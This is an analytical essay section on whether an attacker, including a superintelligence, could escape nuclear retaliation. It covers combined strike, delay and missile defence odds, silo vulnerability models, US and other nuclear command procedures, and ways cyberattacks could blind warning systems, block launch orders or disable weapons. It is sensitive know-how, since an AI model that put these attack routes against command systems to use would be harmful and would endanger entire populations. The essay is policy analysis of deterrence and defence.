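An attacker could escape retaliation by combining methods that each only partly succeed. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an attack on command systems is unlikely to prevent retaliation altogether, but it could plausibly delay the decision to retaliate for minutes or hours. The attacker could use that time to find and destroy weapons it had missed, so it would not have to destroy them all at once. Missile defences could then intercept the few that were launched.

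The table extends the example above. It assumes that each launcher carries one warhead and each submarine 100, that defences stop 90 per cent of warheads, and that a delay gives the attacker a second attempt with the same chances as the first.

| Attack | Chance that no warhead lands |
|---|---|
| Strike alone | 25% |
| Strike and missile defence | 76% |
| Strike and delay | 96% |
| Strike, delay and missile defence | 99% |

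Missile defence helps a great deal against the launchers but hardly at all against the submarines. A defence that stops nine warheads in ten would probably stop a surviving launcher's single warhead, but its chance of stopping all 100 from a submarine is less than one in 30,000. This defence cuts the chance that at least one launcher warhead lands from 70 to 11 per cent, but the chance that at least one submarine warhead lands stays at about 14 per cent.

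The figures for delay are too generous. A submarine that escaped detection the first time probably did so for a reason that may still apply an hour later, such as a quieter engine or a noisier patch of sea. Its crew may also know by then that a war has begun. If the delay works only nine times in ten, the 96 per cent falls to 89.

Failure in one route likewise makes failure in the others more likely. If the attacker fails to prevent launch on warning, for example, its warheads may destroy every silo only after the missiles have launched, and its defences would then face hundreds of missiles instead of a few.

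### The 2006 model of a strike on Russia

Lieber and Press (2006) made the best-known attempt to model a disarming strike. In *The End of MAD?*, they concluded that the United States was close to "nuclear primacy", the ability to destroy another country's long-range nuclear forces in a first strike. They modeled a strike on Russia because it was the hardest case. They later wrote, in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), that they had used the same models Cold War analysts had used to show that a disarming strike was impossible.

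One reason was that there were fewer Russian targets to hit. Russia had 39 per cent fewer long-range bombers, 58 per cent fewer land-based long-range missiles and 80 per cent fewer ballistic-missile submarines than the Soviet Union had in its last days. American missiles had also become more accurate, and some carried more powerful warheads.

The result depended heavily on surprise. Lieber and Press modelled an attack on Russian forces at normal peacetime readiness, with the submarines in port and the mobile missiles in their garrisons. They thought a gap in Russia's radar coverage to the east would let missiles from the Pacific arrive with little or no warning.

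Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, disputed most of this. He noted that American forces had shrunk too, from 1,000 land-based missiles to 500 and from 33 missile submarines to 14, so the Russian reductions were poor evidence of decay. He thought the radar gap was small and that missiles fired from the Pacific could not reach all the necessary targets. Above all, he expected any attack to follow a period of tension, which would give Russia time to disperse its forces.

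The two sides also disagreed about how many mobile missiles were in the field on an ordinary day. Podvig cited evidence that no more than a quarter were supposed to be, and perhaps fewer were in practice. He expected Russia to have as few as 150 land-based missiles by about 2010, half of them mobile, and a quarter of the mobile ones would be about 19. An attacker with a 97 per cent chance of destroying each missile would have only a 56 per cent chance of destroying all 19. Lieber and Press replied that experts they had interviewed said that at times none were on patrol.

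On the radar gap, they answered that stealth bombers and cruise missiles could cover the targets in western Russia. They also doubted that Russian leaders trusted their warning system enough to fire before the warheads landed. But they agreed that a surprise attack in peacetime was very unlikely and that a Russian force on alert would be much less vulnerable.

This concession considerably narrows the 2006 result. Lieber and Press showed that Russia might have been vulnerable outside a crisis, in a posture that its government could change fairly quickly. A reader commenting on Podvig's article observed that the United States could exploit this vulnerability only once, because Russia would respond to any threat to do so by sending its submarines out of port. Lieber and Press were more worried about China. They thought that China would have to disperse its missiles in a crisis, and that American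 leaders might strike first, mistaking this for preparations to attack.

Russian critics doubted that the danger was real. Safranchuk (2006) reported that even conservatives such as the retired general Leonid Ivashov dismissed the idea of American nuclear primacy.

### Can silos still protect missiles?

Lieber and Press (2017) argued more broadly in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology was undermining the ways every nuclear state protects its forces. Better sensors threaten the submarines and mobile launchers that rely on hiding. The evidence is firmer for silos, because the attacker already knows where they are and mainly has to hit them.

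A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017, according to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of the article by Lieber and Press. Lieber and Press thought a plausible strike could destroy as many as 200 silos.

Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, calculated that the chance of two warheads from the land-based Minuteman III missile destroying a Russian silo rose from about 79 per cent in 1985 to about 96 per cent. The warheads' median miss distance fell from 183 metres to about 120. The calculation assumes 335-kiloton warheads and a silo that can withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch.

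An attacker with accurate warheads can also send more of them at each silo. During the Cold War, planners used at most two because of what they called fratricide, in which a warhead that exploded nearby without destroying the silo could wreck or deflect the next one. But if warheads almost never miss, the first either destroys the silo or fails to work, and a dud does not harm the one behind it. Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88*, a review of the 2017 article, that extra warheads can then make up for those that fail in flight.

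If two warheads aimed at a silo destroy it 96 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, one warhead alone would destroy it 80 per cent of the time. Firing two warheads at each of 200 silos would leave about eight silos intact on average, firing three would leave 1.6, and firing four would leave 0.3. Even with four, there would be a 27 per cent chance that at least one silo survived.

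Such an attack takes many warheads. Using four on each of China's 343 silos would require 1,372, about as many as the United States has deployed on all its ballistic missiles. Many of those silos may be empty, but an attacker that can't tell which would have to hit them all. The United States benefits from the same uncertainty on a smaller scale, since it keeps 50 spare silos ready alongside its 400 loaded ones (Kroenig 2018, *The Case for the US ICBM Force*).

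Other simulations have been less favourable to the attacker. In War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, a simulated Russian attack with one warhead per silo left the United States with about 205 of its 400 silo missiles. An attack with all of Russia's deployed ballistic missiles, which put three or four warheads on each silo, still left about 102. If each warhead had independently had the same chance of destroying its target as in the smaller attack, only about 42 would have survived. The additional warheads were evidently less effective than the first ones, perhaps because they were less accurate or because warheads tended to fail together. The United States would also have kept its submarine warheads.

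All these models rest on assumptions that nobody has tested in war. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, warned that estimates varied enormously because nobody knew how reliable or accurate missiles would be in a massive simultaneous launch. The results also depend on how strong the silos are assumed to be. A missile that could destroy a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch would probably fail against one built for 2,000. Guidance has improved a great deal since then, but no country has launched hundreds of missiles at once.

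The evidence on hidden forces drew sharper criticism. Ludvik pointed out that Lieber and Press had to rely on Cold War data on Soviet submarines because current capabilities are secret. Their analysis of mobile launchers covered North Korea's roads, and they acknowledged in a footnote that the results did not apply directly to Russia or China. Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid reason to think American SSBNs were becoming vulnerable. These objections leave the case that silos are vulnerable largely intact, but a state that can destroy only silos would not escape retaliation from Russia, China or the United States.

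### Smaller weapons and fewer deaths

Better accuracy also lets an attacker use much smaller weapons. The radius within which a warhead destroys a silo grows with the cube root of its yield, so if the typical miss distance halves, a warhead with one-eighth of the yield is just as likely to destroy the silo. Press estimates that the accuracy of American missiles has roughly doubled twice since 1985, so one sixty-fourth of the yield would now be enough. For a 335-kiloton warhead, that would be about 5 kilotons.

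A very accurate warhead can also destroy some hardened targets by exploding in the air, which produces little or no fallout. Pimpale estimates that a strike with precise low-yield weapons might kill tens of thousands of people, compared with the tens of millions once expected to die from fallout. That would still be horrific, but Pimpale argues that nations are willing to start wars that kill that many people.

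This estimate is doubtful for a complete disarming strike. Small warheads are enough when the attacker knows exactly where the target is. But most public models assume that the attacker bombards the whole area where a mobile launcher might be, which requires large warheads or many small ones. An attacker would need excellent tracking to destroy the launchers while killing relatively few people.

An attacker might eventually be able to destroy some of its targets with conventional weapons. The Carnegie Endowment's *Assessing U.S. Options for the Future of the ICBM Force* noted that analysts already expect silos to become more vulnerable to them, and Ludvik found that leaders who considered attacking another state's nuclear weapons tended to prefer conventional means. But a conventional bomb has to hit a silo directly. The most powerful American one explodes with the force of 3 to 5 tons of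 TNT, according to Lieber and Press, compared with roughly 300 tons for the smallest American nuclear weapon. Because the margin for error is smaller, bad weather or jamming could easily make a conventional bomb miss.

### How many survivors are too many?

Strategists have long disagreed about whether an attacker must destroy all of its opponent's nuclear weapons to escape retaliation. In the 1970s, the American official Paul Nitze feared that the Soviet Union could destroy most American silo missiles with a fraction of its own. Moscow would still have enough warheads to threaten American cities, so Washington might not dare to retaliate. Soviet leaders could use the mere prospect of such an attack for blackmail. Opponents such as Bundy and the physicist Richard Garwin doubted that the attack would work. They also argued, as Leitenberg summarizes their view, that no Soviet leader could assume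 the United States would not respond.

Press describes a similar division today. Some theorists think that even a small chance of losing a couple of cities will deter nearly any rational leader. Podvig takes this view, and contrasts it with the Soviet requirement in the early 1980s for a guaranteed 200 warheads in retaliation. Others think that deterrence has to work against an enraged or desperate leader in the middle of a war, and that retaliation must therefore be certain and very large. Press notes that almost all nuclear states have preferred the second standard for their own forces. A smaller threat might still deter them, because a cautious government may assume that few of its own weapons would survive an attack but that some of its enemy's would.

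People who value damage limitation are mostly thinking of a war that has already begun. Lieber and Press argue that a weaker state facing conventional defeat, such as North Korea in a war with the United States, might use nuclear weapons to force a stalemate, since its leaders could expect prison or death if they lost. An American president who could destroy most of the weaker state's arsenal would have a better response, even if a few weapons survived.

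The appeal of striking first to limit damage depends on how likely leaders think an enemy attack is. Suppose a country expects 300 warheads to land on it if the enemy strikes first, but only ten if it strikes first itself. If its leaders count only the warheads that land at home, striking first looks better once they put the chance of an enemy attack above 10 in 300, or about 3 per cent. This exaggerates the advantage, because the first ten warheads could hit the largest cities. If those ten did a third of the harm that 300 would do, the chance of an enemy attack would have to exceed 33 per cent. In ordinary times, when leaders consider an attack very unlikely, it would be absurd to accept ten warheads. Striking first becomes attractive only when they think nuclear war is coming, so a mistaken belief that it is coming could be enough to start one.

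Preparing for damage limitation also has drawbacks in peacetime. In the Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023), Lieber and Press themselves warned against planning only for counterforce. A country needs a very large arsenal to absorb an attack and then destroy hundreds of hardened military sites, and building one would probably encourage a three-way arms race with Russia and China.

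No great power has launched a disarming strike against a smaller nuclear state, although some have considered it. Ludvik attributes this restraint mainly to the smaller states' conventional forces, but also to alliances, norms and geography. Fear that a few warheads would survive may have contributed, but these cases can't show that it would have been enough by itself.

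## How do nuclear command systems ensure that retaliation can be ordered?

A nuclear weapon that survives a first strike can be used to retaliate only if someone with the authority to order its launch can still reach its crew. Nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) systems exist partly to keep that link open. According to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the American system has about 250 components, including satellites, radars, aircraft and command centres. The armed services added them piecemeal from the 1950s onwards, and *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) notes that the result is often described as a patchwork.

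The system has to meet two demands, which specialists call "always/never". Crews must always be able to carry out a president's order, even after an attack, and must never be able to fire without one. These demands conflict because every extra lock or code could also prevent retaliation.

### From detection to launch

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines about a minute after launch. Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts then track the missile in flight. Satellites and radars work on different physical principles, so one fault is unlikely to affect both. The sunlight that caused a false alarm from Soviet satellites in 1983, for instance, would not have shown up on radar.

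Warning teams in Colorado and Nebraska have a few minutes to report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that missiles are coming. If their confidence is medium or high, officers call the president and whichever advisers they can reach.

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to agree. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase, called the "football", that contains a list of prepared strikes. The president can also decide to wait. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) quotes a former aide who compared the list to a "Denny's breakfast menu". To order a strike, the president reads out a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code proves the president's identity but does not unlock any weapons.

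The Pentagon's command centre sends the president's order as an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the missiles. Launch crews check the message against codes kept in their safes. Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 silo missiles, and any two of them can launch all 50 even if the other three refuse. A submarine launch reportedly takes four people. The crews would not know why the president had given the order, so anyone who wanted to question it would have to do so at the command centre before the message went out.

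Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, set out a timeline for an attack by Russian land-based missiles in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). The last column of the table is a rough calculation for a missile fired from a submarine near the American coast. It assumes a 15-minute flight, based on the Congressional Research Service's estimate, and uses Blair's durations for every step after the decision.

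| Step | Land-based attack (minutes after launch) | Close-in submarine attack (minutes after launch) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Warning teams report their confidence | 4 | 4 |
| Officers notify the president | 4–9 | 4–5 |
| A commander briefs the president on the options | 9–10 | no time |
| Radars confirm the attack | 10–15 | depends on the launch point |
| Latest decision that saves all the silo missiles | 17 | 5 |
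| Command centre sends the order | 18–20 | 6–8 |
| Crews check the order and unlock the missiles | 20–22 | 8–10 |
| Silo missiles leave | 22–27 | 10–15 |
| Attacking warheads begin to land | 27–30 | 15 |
| American submarines begin to fire | 35–40 | 23–28 |

In the land-based attack, the president has about seven minutes to decide after the briefing. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service put it at less than ten minutes, while Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear policy specialist, puts it at two or three at best. All these estimates assume that the advisers answer the phone, which Blair notes they sometimes fail to do in exercises.

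In the submarine attack, the president would have to decide within about a minute of the first warning report. A decision at minute ten would still allow some silo missiles to launch, but Blair (2007) puts the shortest flight times at 12 minutes, which leaves even less time. A few missiles fired at Washington might also kill the president before any order went out. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study for Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) judged an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time.

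### How the links survive an attack

The main protection is redundancy. If the Pentagon's command centre is destroyed, either Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska or an underground alternate near Camp David can send the order. Blair thinks the Nebraska headquarters would probably take over, because it is always on high alert. However, an attacker knows where all three sites are.

The United States therefore also has command posts on aircraft. Four modified Boeing 747s, the E-4Bs, can carry the president or the defence secretary. Cortino and Murphy write that at least one is always in the air, whereas Knight-Boyle says only that one is always ready to take off within minutes. The difference matters because a submarine attack could destroy an aircraft on the runway. A second type, the E-6B, relays orders to submarines and can launch the silo missiles if their control centres have been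 destroyed.

Orders also travel by several routes, including landlines, hardened satellites and radio at widely separated frequencies, so that an attack on one, such as cutting cables or destroying satellites, does not disable the others. Submarines are the hardest to reach because seawater blocks most radio signals. Very low frequencies penetrate a short way, but they carry data slowly and only in one direction, which is one reason to keep the order so short. A submerged crew cannot reply without risking detection, so commanders may not know whether it has received the order.

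Some attacks could damage several routes at once. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable unprotected electronics over a very wide area. The Reagan administration paid for better protection in the 1980s, the last major upgrade before the current one. Cortino and Murphy report that experts frequently question whether the communications would survive a nuclear war, and no test can settle the question.

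According to Knight-Boyle, older nuclear command systems were largely invulnerable to cyberattack because they had no internet connection, and modernization will make the system more exposed. But ageing equipment breaks down and becomes hard to repair. The Congressional Budget Office expects the United States to spend $154 billion on maintaining and replacing NC3 between 2025 and 2034.

Other nuclear states organize command differently. Russia's system most resembles the American one and has its own warning satellites and radars. Its president, defence minister and chief of the general staff each have a nuclear briefcase, but outsiders do not know for certain whether a launch requires more than one of them. China puts its nuclear forces under the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. It traditionally stored most warheads apart from their missiles and planned to retaliate only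 after an attack, though it has since been building the satellites and radars needed to respond faster. An attack on Britain would not destroy its patrolling submarine, so Britain has the least need for speed and normally keeps the submarine at several days' notice to fire.

### Launch on warning

Launch on warning gets the silo missiles out before they can be destroyed, and the order out before an attack can cut communications. Both the United States and Russia have built their command systems to allow it, through a process Blair described as "going to war by checklist". American officials prefer the term "launch under attack".

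Analysts disagree about how much this pushes a president towards firing. Knight-Boyle quotes William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina, who wrote that American policy drives the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Chambers and colleagues point out that a president can always choose to wait. They recommend keeping the option to launch under attack, since an attacker who expects to hit empty silos has less reason to attack. But they also want forces and communications strong enough that no president would feel forced to use it.

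The United States could lose all 400 silo missiles and still retaliate from its submarines, so a president who trusted the command system to survive would have little need to rush a launch decision. But fear of losing contact with the submarines might lead a president to launch on a false warning.

False warnings have happened several times. In November 1979, American screens showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American submarine missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Specialists still disagree about how close that came to a launch. Mistakes can also happen as orders pass down the chain of command. According to Bruce Blair,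 a former American missile launch officer, Strategic Command once retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one during an exercise.

### Giving the authority to somebody else

A leader can also authorize others in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack kills or isolates the leader. President Eisenhower did this in the 1950s, when the United States had little early warning and no quick way to send orders. In 1956 he allowed air-defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. In 1959 he approved instructions that let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach him or had no time to try.

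This made it pointless to attack Washington in the hope of preventing retaliation, but it also let more people start a nuclear war. In a 1961 memorandum that Knight-Boyle quotes, Bundy warned President Kennedy that an officer who faced a major Russian move and could not reach the White House might start an all-out nuclear war on his own. Standing orders between 1957 and 1968 were even more dangerous. If the president died or disappeared during an attack, they called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China, even if China had no part in the attack. President Johnson changed the orders in October 1968, after every adviser at a meeting about them recommended major revisions.

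Later presidents took back the remaining delegated authority as warning and communications improved. The last known delegation, which let the commander of North American air defence use low-yield weapons under strict conditions, appears to have ended in 1992. American submarine crews were technically able to fire without an outside code until 1997. Much of this history remains secret, so it is hard to be sure that nothing similar exists today. Without delegation, if an attack killed the president, officers would have to work out who was next in line, find that person and connect them to a command centre, possibly within minutes.

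### Britain's letters of last resort

British submarine crews can still fire without a code from shore. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters, one for the safe of each missile submarine, telling the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the British government. The choices reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the captain and putting the submarine under an ally's command. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

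The letters' existence is well documented, but their contents and the exact tests a captain must apply before opening one are secret. One test is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The secrecy probably helps deterrence, since an attacker cannot rule out that the letter orders retaliation. The main accident risk is that a captain wrongly concludes that Britain has been destroyed. A broken radio alone should not cause this mistake, because the captain has several things to check and, with the submarine still hidden, plenty of time to check them.

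### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once somebody had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could no longer communicate with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. Command rockets could then fly over the country, broadcasting the launch order to any surviving missiles. The United States developed rockets for a similar purpose in the 1960s, but without the automatic transfer of authority.

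It is unclear how much of Perimeter still operates. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on duty, while Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may be active in some form. In their account, a person makes the final decision to fire, although some have claimed that the system could fire with nobody involved.

Perimeter could make a false alarm less dangerous. A Soviet leader who saw an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the attack was real and killed the leadership. It also created a risk, because an accidental nuclear explosion in Moscow could set off the sensors and cut communications at the same time. The officer in the bunker would then have to decide, with very little information, whether a war had started. Perimeter did little to deter anyone during the Cold War because the Soviet Union kept it secret.

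### Would automating launch make threats more effective?

A fully automatic system would go further than Perimeter by removing the officer. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether this would make a nuclear threat more believable, since a computer would launch even if doing so were suicidal. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO targets if the alliance attacked Russian forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

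The first experiment, with 800 members of the public, supported the theory. People who read about the automatic system put the chance of Russia carrying out its threat 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more reluctant to defy the threat, with 20 per cent strongly opposed to a NATO attack, compared with 11 per cent of the other group. In a second experiment, with about 1,060 people and less dramatic wording, people again found the automatic threat more believable, but the effect on their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

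The third experiment surveyed 117 members of Parliament, each of whom saw both versions. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both, but their support for attacking was about nine points lower when the system was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar technology, or may have thought automation would give them a better excuse for backing down. Their later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), does not separate the three experiments when it says that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down.

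The results are weaker than that summary suggests, and the scenario probably exaggerates the effect. In it, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, whereas a real government would have to wonder whether Putin was bluffing or had kept a way to switch it off.

The experiments also tested a threat meant to protect a conquest, which is hard to believe because carrying it out could destroy Russia. A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack is already much more credible, so automation might add little to deterrence for a state whose command system can survive. Automation would be more tempting for a state that feared losing its leaders and communications in the first few minutes of an attack. The United States and China agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Russia has made no such commitment.

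## Could superhuman cyberattacks silence nuclear command systems?

Victims of a cyberattack on their command centres, unlike survivors of a missile strike, might not know that a war had begun. The nuclear policy specialist James Acton notes in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) that a loss of data may look like an ordinary malfunction, which would leave the attacker free to strike again by surprise.

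A superintelligence could also start looking for vulnerabilities immediately, without waiting for new factories to be built. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that hacking was both the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and the hardest to assess.

### Four things an attacker might try

A cyberattack could blind early-warning systems, block or corrupt the launch order, disable the weapons themselves, or reveal where they are. Only disabling the weapons or permanently blocking the order would prevent retaliation without a further attack.

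An attacker could blind the victim's warning satellites and radars by cutting off their data or replacing it with something reassuring. Stuxnet, a virus that the United States and Israel reportedly built to wreck Iranian uranium centrifuges, showed the plant's operators normal readings while the machines failed. Blinding the warning systems would hide a nuclear attack for half an hour at most, until the warheads exploded. The victim would be unable to launch on warning and might lose most of its silo missiles, but its submarines at sea would be unaffected.

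Blocking the launch order could last longer, since crews do not fire if no order arrives or if the order fails their checks. Acton finds the idea of a "kill switch" that permanently shuts down a command system fanciful. With enough time, a state could find ways to use its weapons without electronics, and some states may have already prepared them. He thinks an attacker would get a "pause button" at best. Its effect would be uneven, because nuclear states probably have several overlapping systems, and some would recover sooner than others.

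A longer pause is harder to maintain. Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of keeping all the victim's links down through any given hour. If the hours are independent, the attacker has an 86 per cent chance of lasting three hours but only a 29 per cent chance of lasting a day. The hours would not really be independent, since lasting ten of them would suggest that the attacker's methods were working. But the victim would be improvising new links the whole time, and it needs to get only one short message through.

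Disabling the weapons would be the most complete success, because an attacker who planted a permanent fault in every surviving missile would not need to block the launch order. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) mentions reports that the United States may have manipulated data inside North Korea's missile systems, so the idea is not pure speculation. A state with several kinds of missile would be harder to disarm this way than Britain, which has only one. Acton points out that, in the extreme case, a victim might discover the attack only when it tried to launch.

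Spying could show an attacker where to aim, though it would not stop any missiles itself. A spy inside the opponent's network might follow its mobile launchers for as long as the access lasted, whereas a satellite in low orbit cannot watch one place continuously. A state can defend against this fairly cheaply by not keeping precise records of where its launchers are, or by putting false locations in the records for spies to find.

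An attacker would therefore probably combine hacking with a strike. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) argues that disabling networks alone would achieve little, because a blinded adversary would eventually recover and would rush to ready its weapons. Its example is Canopy Wing, a secret American programme described in documents obtained by an East German intelligence officer. The programme reportedly included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to send false commands to the Soviet submarine fleet. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that anyone would seriously have planned this without also planning to destroy the Soviet missiles.

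Even a short pause could greatly help an attacker that does strike. In the earlier example of three submarines and 40 launchers, a reliable delay raised the chance of no warhead landing from 25 to 96 per cent.

### Evidence of weakness

Official reviews have criticized American nuclear communications for decades. In 1979, a Strategic Air Command group called the warning and communications systems "fragile". Two years later, a Pentagon report found that the United States could not be sure its leaders would survive and stay connected to their forces. Those reviews focused mainly on threats from nuclear explosions, electronic warfare and sabotage. Gartzke and Lindsay, who quote both, say that the system has improved since, although a 2015 audit still found "known capability gaps or deficiencies".

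Hacking became a prominent concern later. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the United States could not be confident that its critical computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated and well-resourced opponent. It urged the Pentagon to ensure that at least the nuclear forces would survive such an attack.

In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on security tests of weapons under development. Lin (2021), in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, lists the results. Pentagon testers needed an hour to get into one system and a day to take full control of it. On another, they displayed a message telling operators to insert two quarters to continue. Operators sometimes detected the testers and did nothing. Programme officials nevertheless said their systems were secure and dismissed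 some results as unrealistic.

The GAO did not name the weapons, so its findings are only indirect evidence about nuclear command. They suggest that the Pentagon was not very good at securing expensive and important systems. Lin also warns that the tests probably revealed only a fraction of the flaws, because testers did not examine every programme or imitate the full range of threats.

In October 2010, a badly installed circuit card caused launch crews in Wyoming to lose contact with a whole squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles for about 45 minutes. The Air Force said that an airborne command post could still have launched them. Blair, the former launch officer, wrote in 2017 that government investigators had also found a flaw that could have let hackers disable Minuteman missiles for days or weeks.

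Most of this evidence is American, partly because the United States publishes more of its audits than other nuclear states do. Gartzke and Lindsay expect other countries to have similar or worse problems. But silencing a nuclear force takes far more than finding flaws in it. In 2010, the crews lost contact with 50 of the 450 silo missiles the United States then had, and with none of its submarines.

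### AI hacking in late 2026

By late 2026, AI systems could find flaws in well-defended software within hours. In the most striking example, US intelligence agencies tested Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic, against their own classified systems. The two accounts of what happened differ considerably.

Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA). An unnamed official later told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified certain flaws within hours, which did not mean that it could exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

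The official's version is safer to rely on, though it comes from a single anonymous source. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, stresses that the agencies were probing their own defences and that nobody has claimed an outsider broke in. An enemy would first have to reach those networks, and the test did not show that this was possible. Neither account mentions nuclear command systems.

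Finley reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts told the Trump administration in June that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and weaponizing flaws, but "not uniquely good". If they were right, both rival governments and the people defending nuclear networks would soon have similar tools.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, withheld their methods and did not name the affected algorithms. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

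Nuclear commanders use cryptography to hide messages from eavesdroppers and to let crews check that an order is genuine. Anyone who broke it might be able to read or forge orders. The companies' statement does not mention nuclear systems, but the government evidently saw a military risk. Three days earlier, the NSA had told the operators of national security systems to move faster to "post-quantum" cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the advisory asked them to list the vulnerable algorithms they use and decide what to do about equipment they cannot patch. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages. An adversary that could decrypt old messages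 might learn a good deal about how a command system works.

The new standards may not be final either. The companies say their December findings do not affect these standards. But Otto reports that separate research by Anthropic weakened the mathematics behind two of them, without producing a practical attack, and left the company "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run.

The launch order may be much harder to forge. The advisory concerns public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret. Launch crews already share secret codes with their commanders and keep those codes in locked safes. In the 1940s, the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that a message is unbreakable if the sender combines it with a random key at least as long as the message and never reuses that key. Even a superintelligence could not decipher it without stealing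 the key. This method is impractical for most of the internet but practical for a 150-character order. Nuclear states keep secret how widely they use it.

### Which obstacles would a superintelligence remove?

An operation against NC3 would need long reconnaissance, experts on the particular systems, rehearsal, and some idea of how the enemy's staff would react when things went wrong. Lindsay thinks even mature intelligence agencies would struggle with this. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars, and its target was a fuel plant, which is presumably easier to attack than a working deterrent. Much of that effort was skilled labour, which a superintelligence could supply in abundance, but some of the other obstacles have little to do with labour.

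Acton quotes three Russian experts, including a former general in the missile forces, who think Russia's nuclear command systems are probably not vulnerable to hacking because they are isolated and well protected. But another Russian scholar called cyber weapons "probably the most dangerous development" among the new non-nuclear threats, because they might paralyse the whole command system.

However intelligent an attacker is, it cannot send data to a machine that has no connection to the outside world. It would have to get a person or a device inside, which is possible because people maintain isolated systems and bring them new equipment. The Pentagon's testers found a system whose security kept out remote users but not insiders or people nearby. A superintelligence might be very good at deceiving or recruiting such people. This would still be slower and riskier than attacking remotely,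 and much of it would have to happen long before a war.

Varied equipment would probably protect nuclear command systems less against a superintelligence than it does against today's attackers. Lindsay recommends mixing different systems so that no single flaw can disable them all, and Winter-Levy says that nuclear states use different networks, frequencies and software. This variety multiplies the work for a human team, but a superintelligence could study every system at once. If an order can travel by six independent routes, an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of blocking each one would block all six 53 per cent of the time. With a 99 per cent chance for each route, the attacker would block all six 94 per cent of the time. But hacking could not block a route that uses no computer, such as an officer carrying a written message.

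Lin observes that the old American command system has never failed catastrophically, and that nobody can yet say this of a modernized one. He recommends running both for several years, despite the cost, until the new one has proved reliable. If the United States replaces old equipment with connected digital systems too quickly, it could remove one of the obstacles an attacker faces.

The inability to rehearse would remain a serious problem for an attacker. Winter-Levy pointed out that an attacker cannot test its malware on the real target, because a test might look like the start of a first strike. It would have to use a model of the target, which would be only as good as its knowledge of a very secret network. A superintelligence could build far better models from the same information and infer a great deal from small clues, but it could not reliably deduce details such as whether an air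 base keeps a spare radio in storage.

War would also make the model outdated. Lindsay notes that networks change once fighting starts, as equipment gets damaged and the defender switches to methods it has kept in reserve. A cyberattack would therefore be most reliable in its first minutes. This suits an attacker that only wants to delay launch on warning, but not one that needs to keep a submarine fleet silent for a week.

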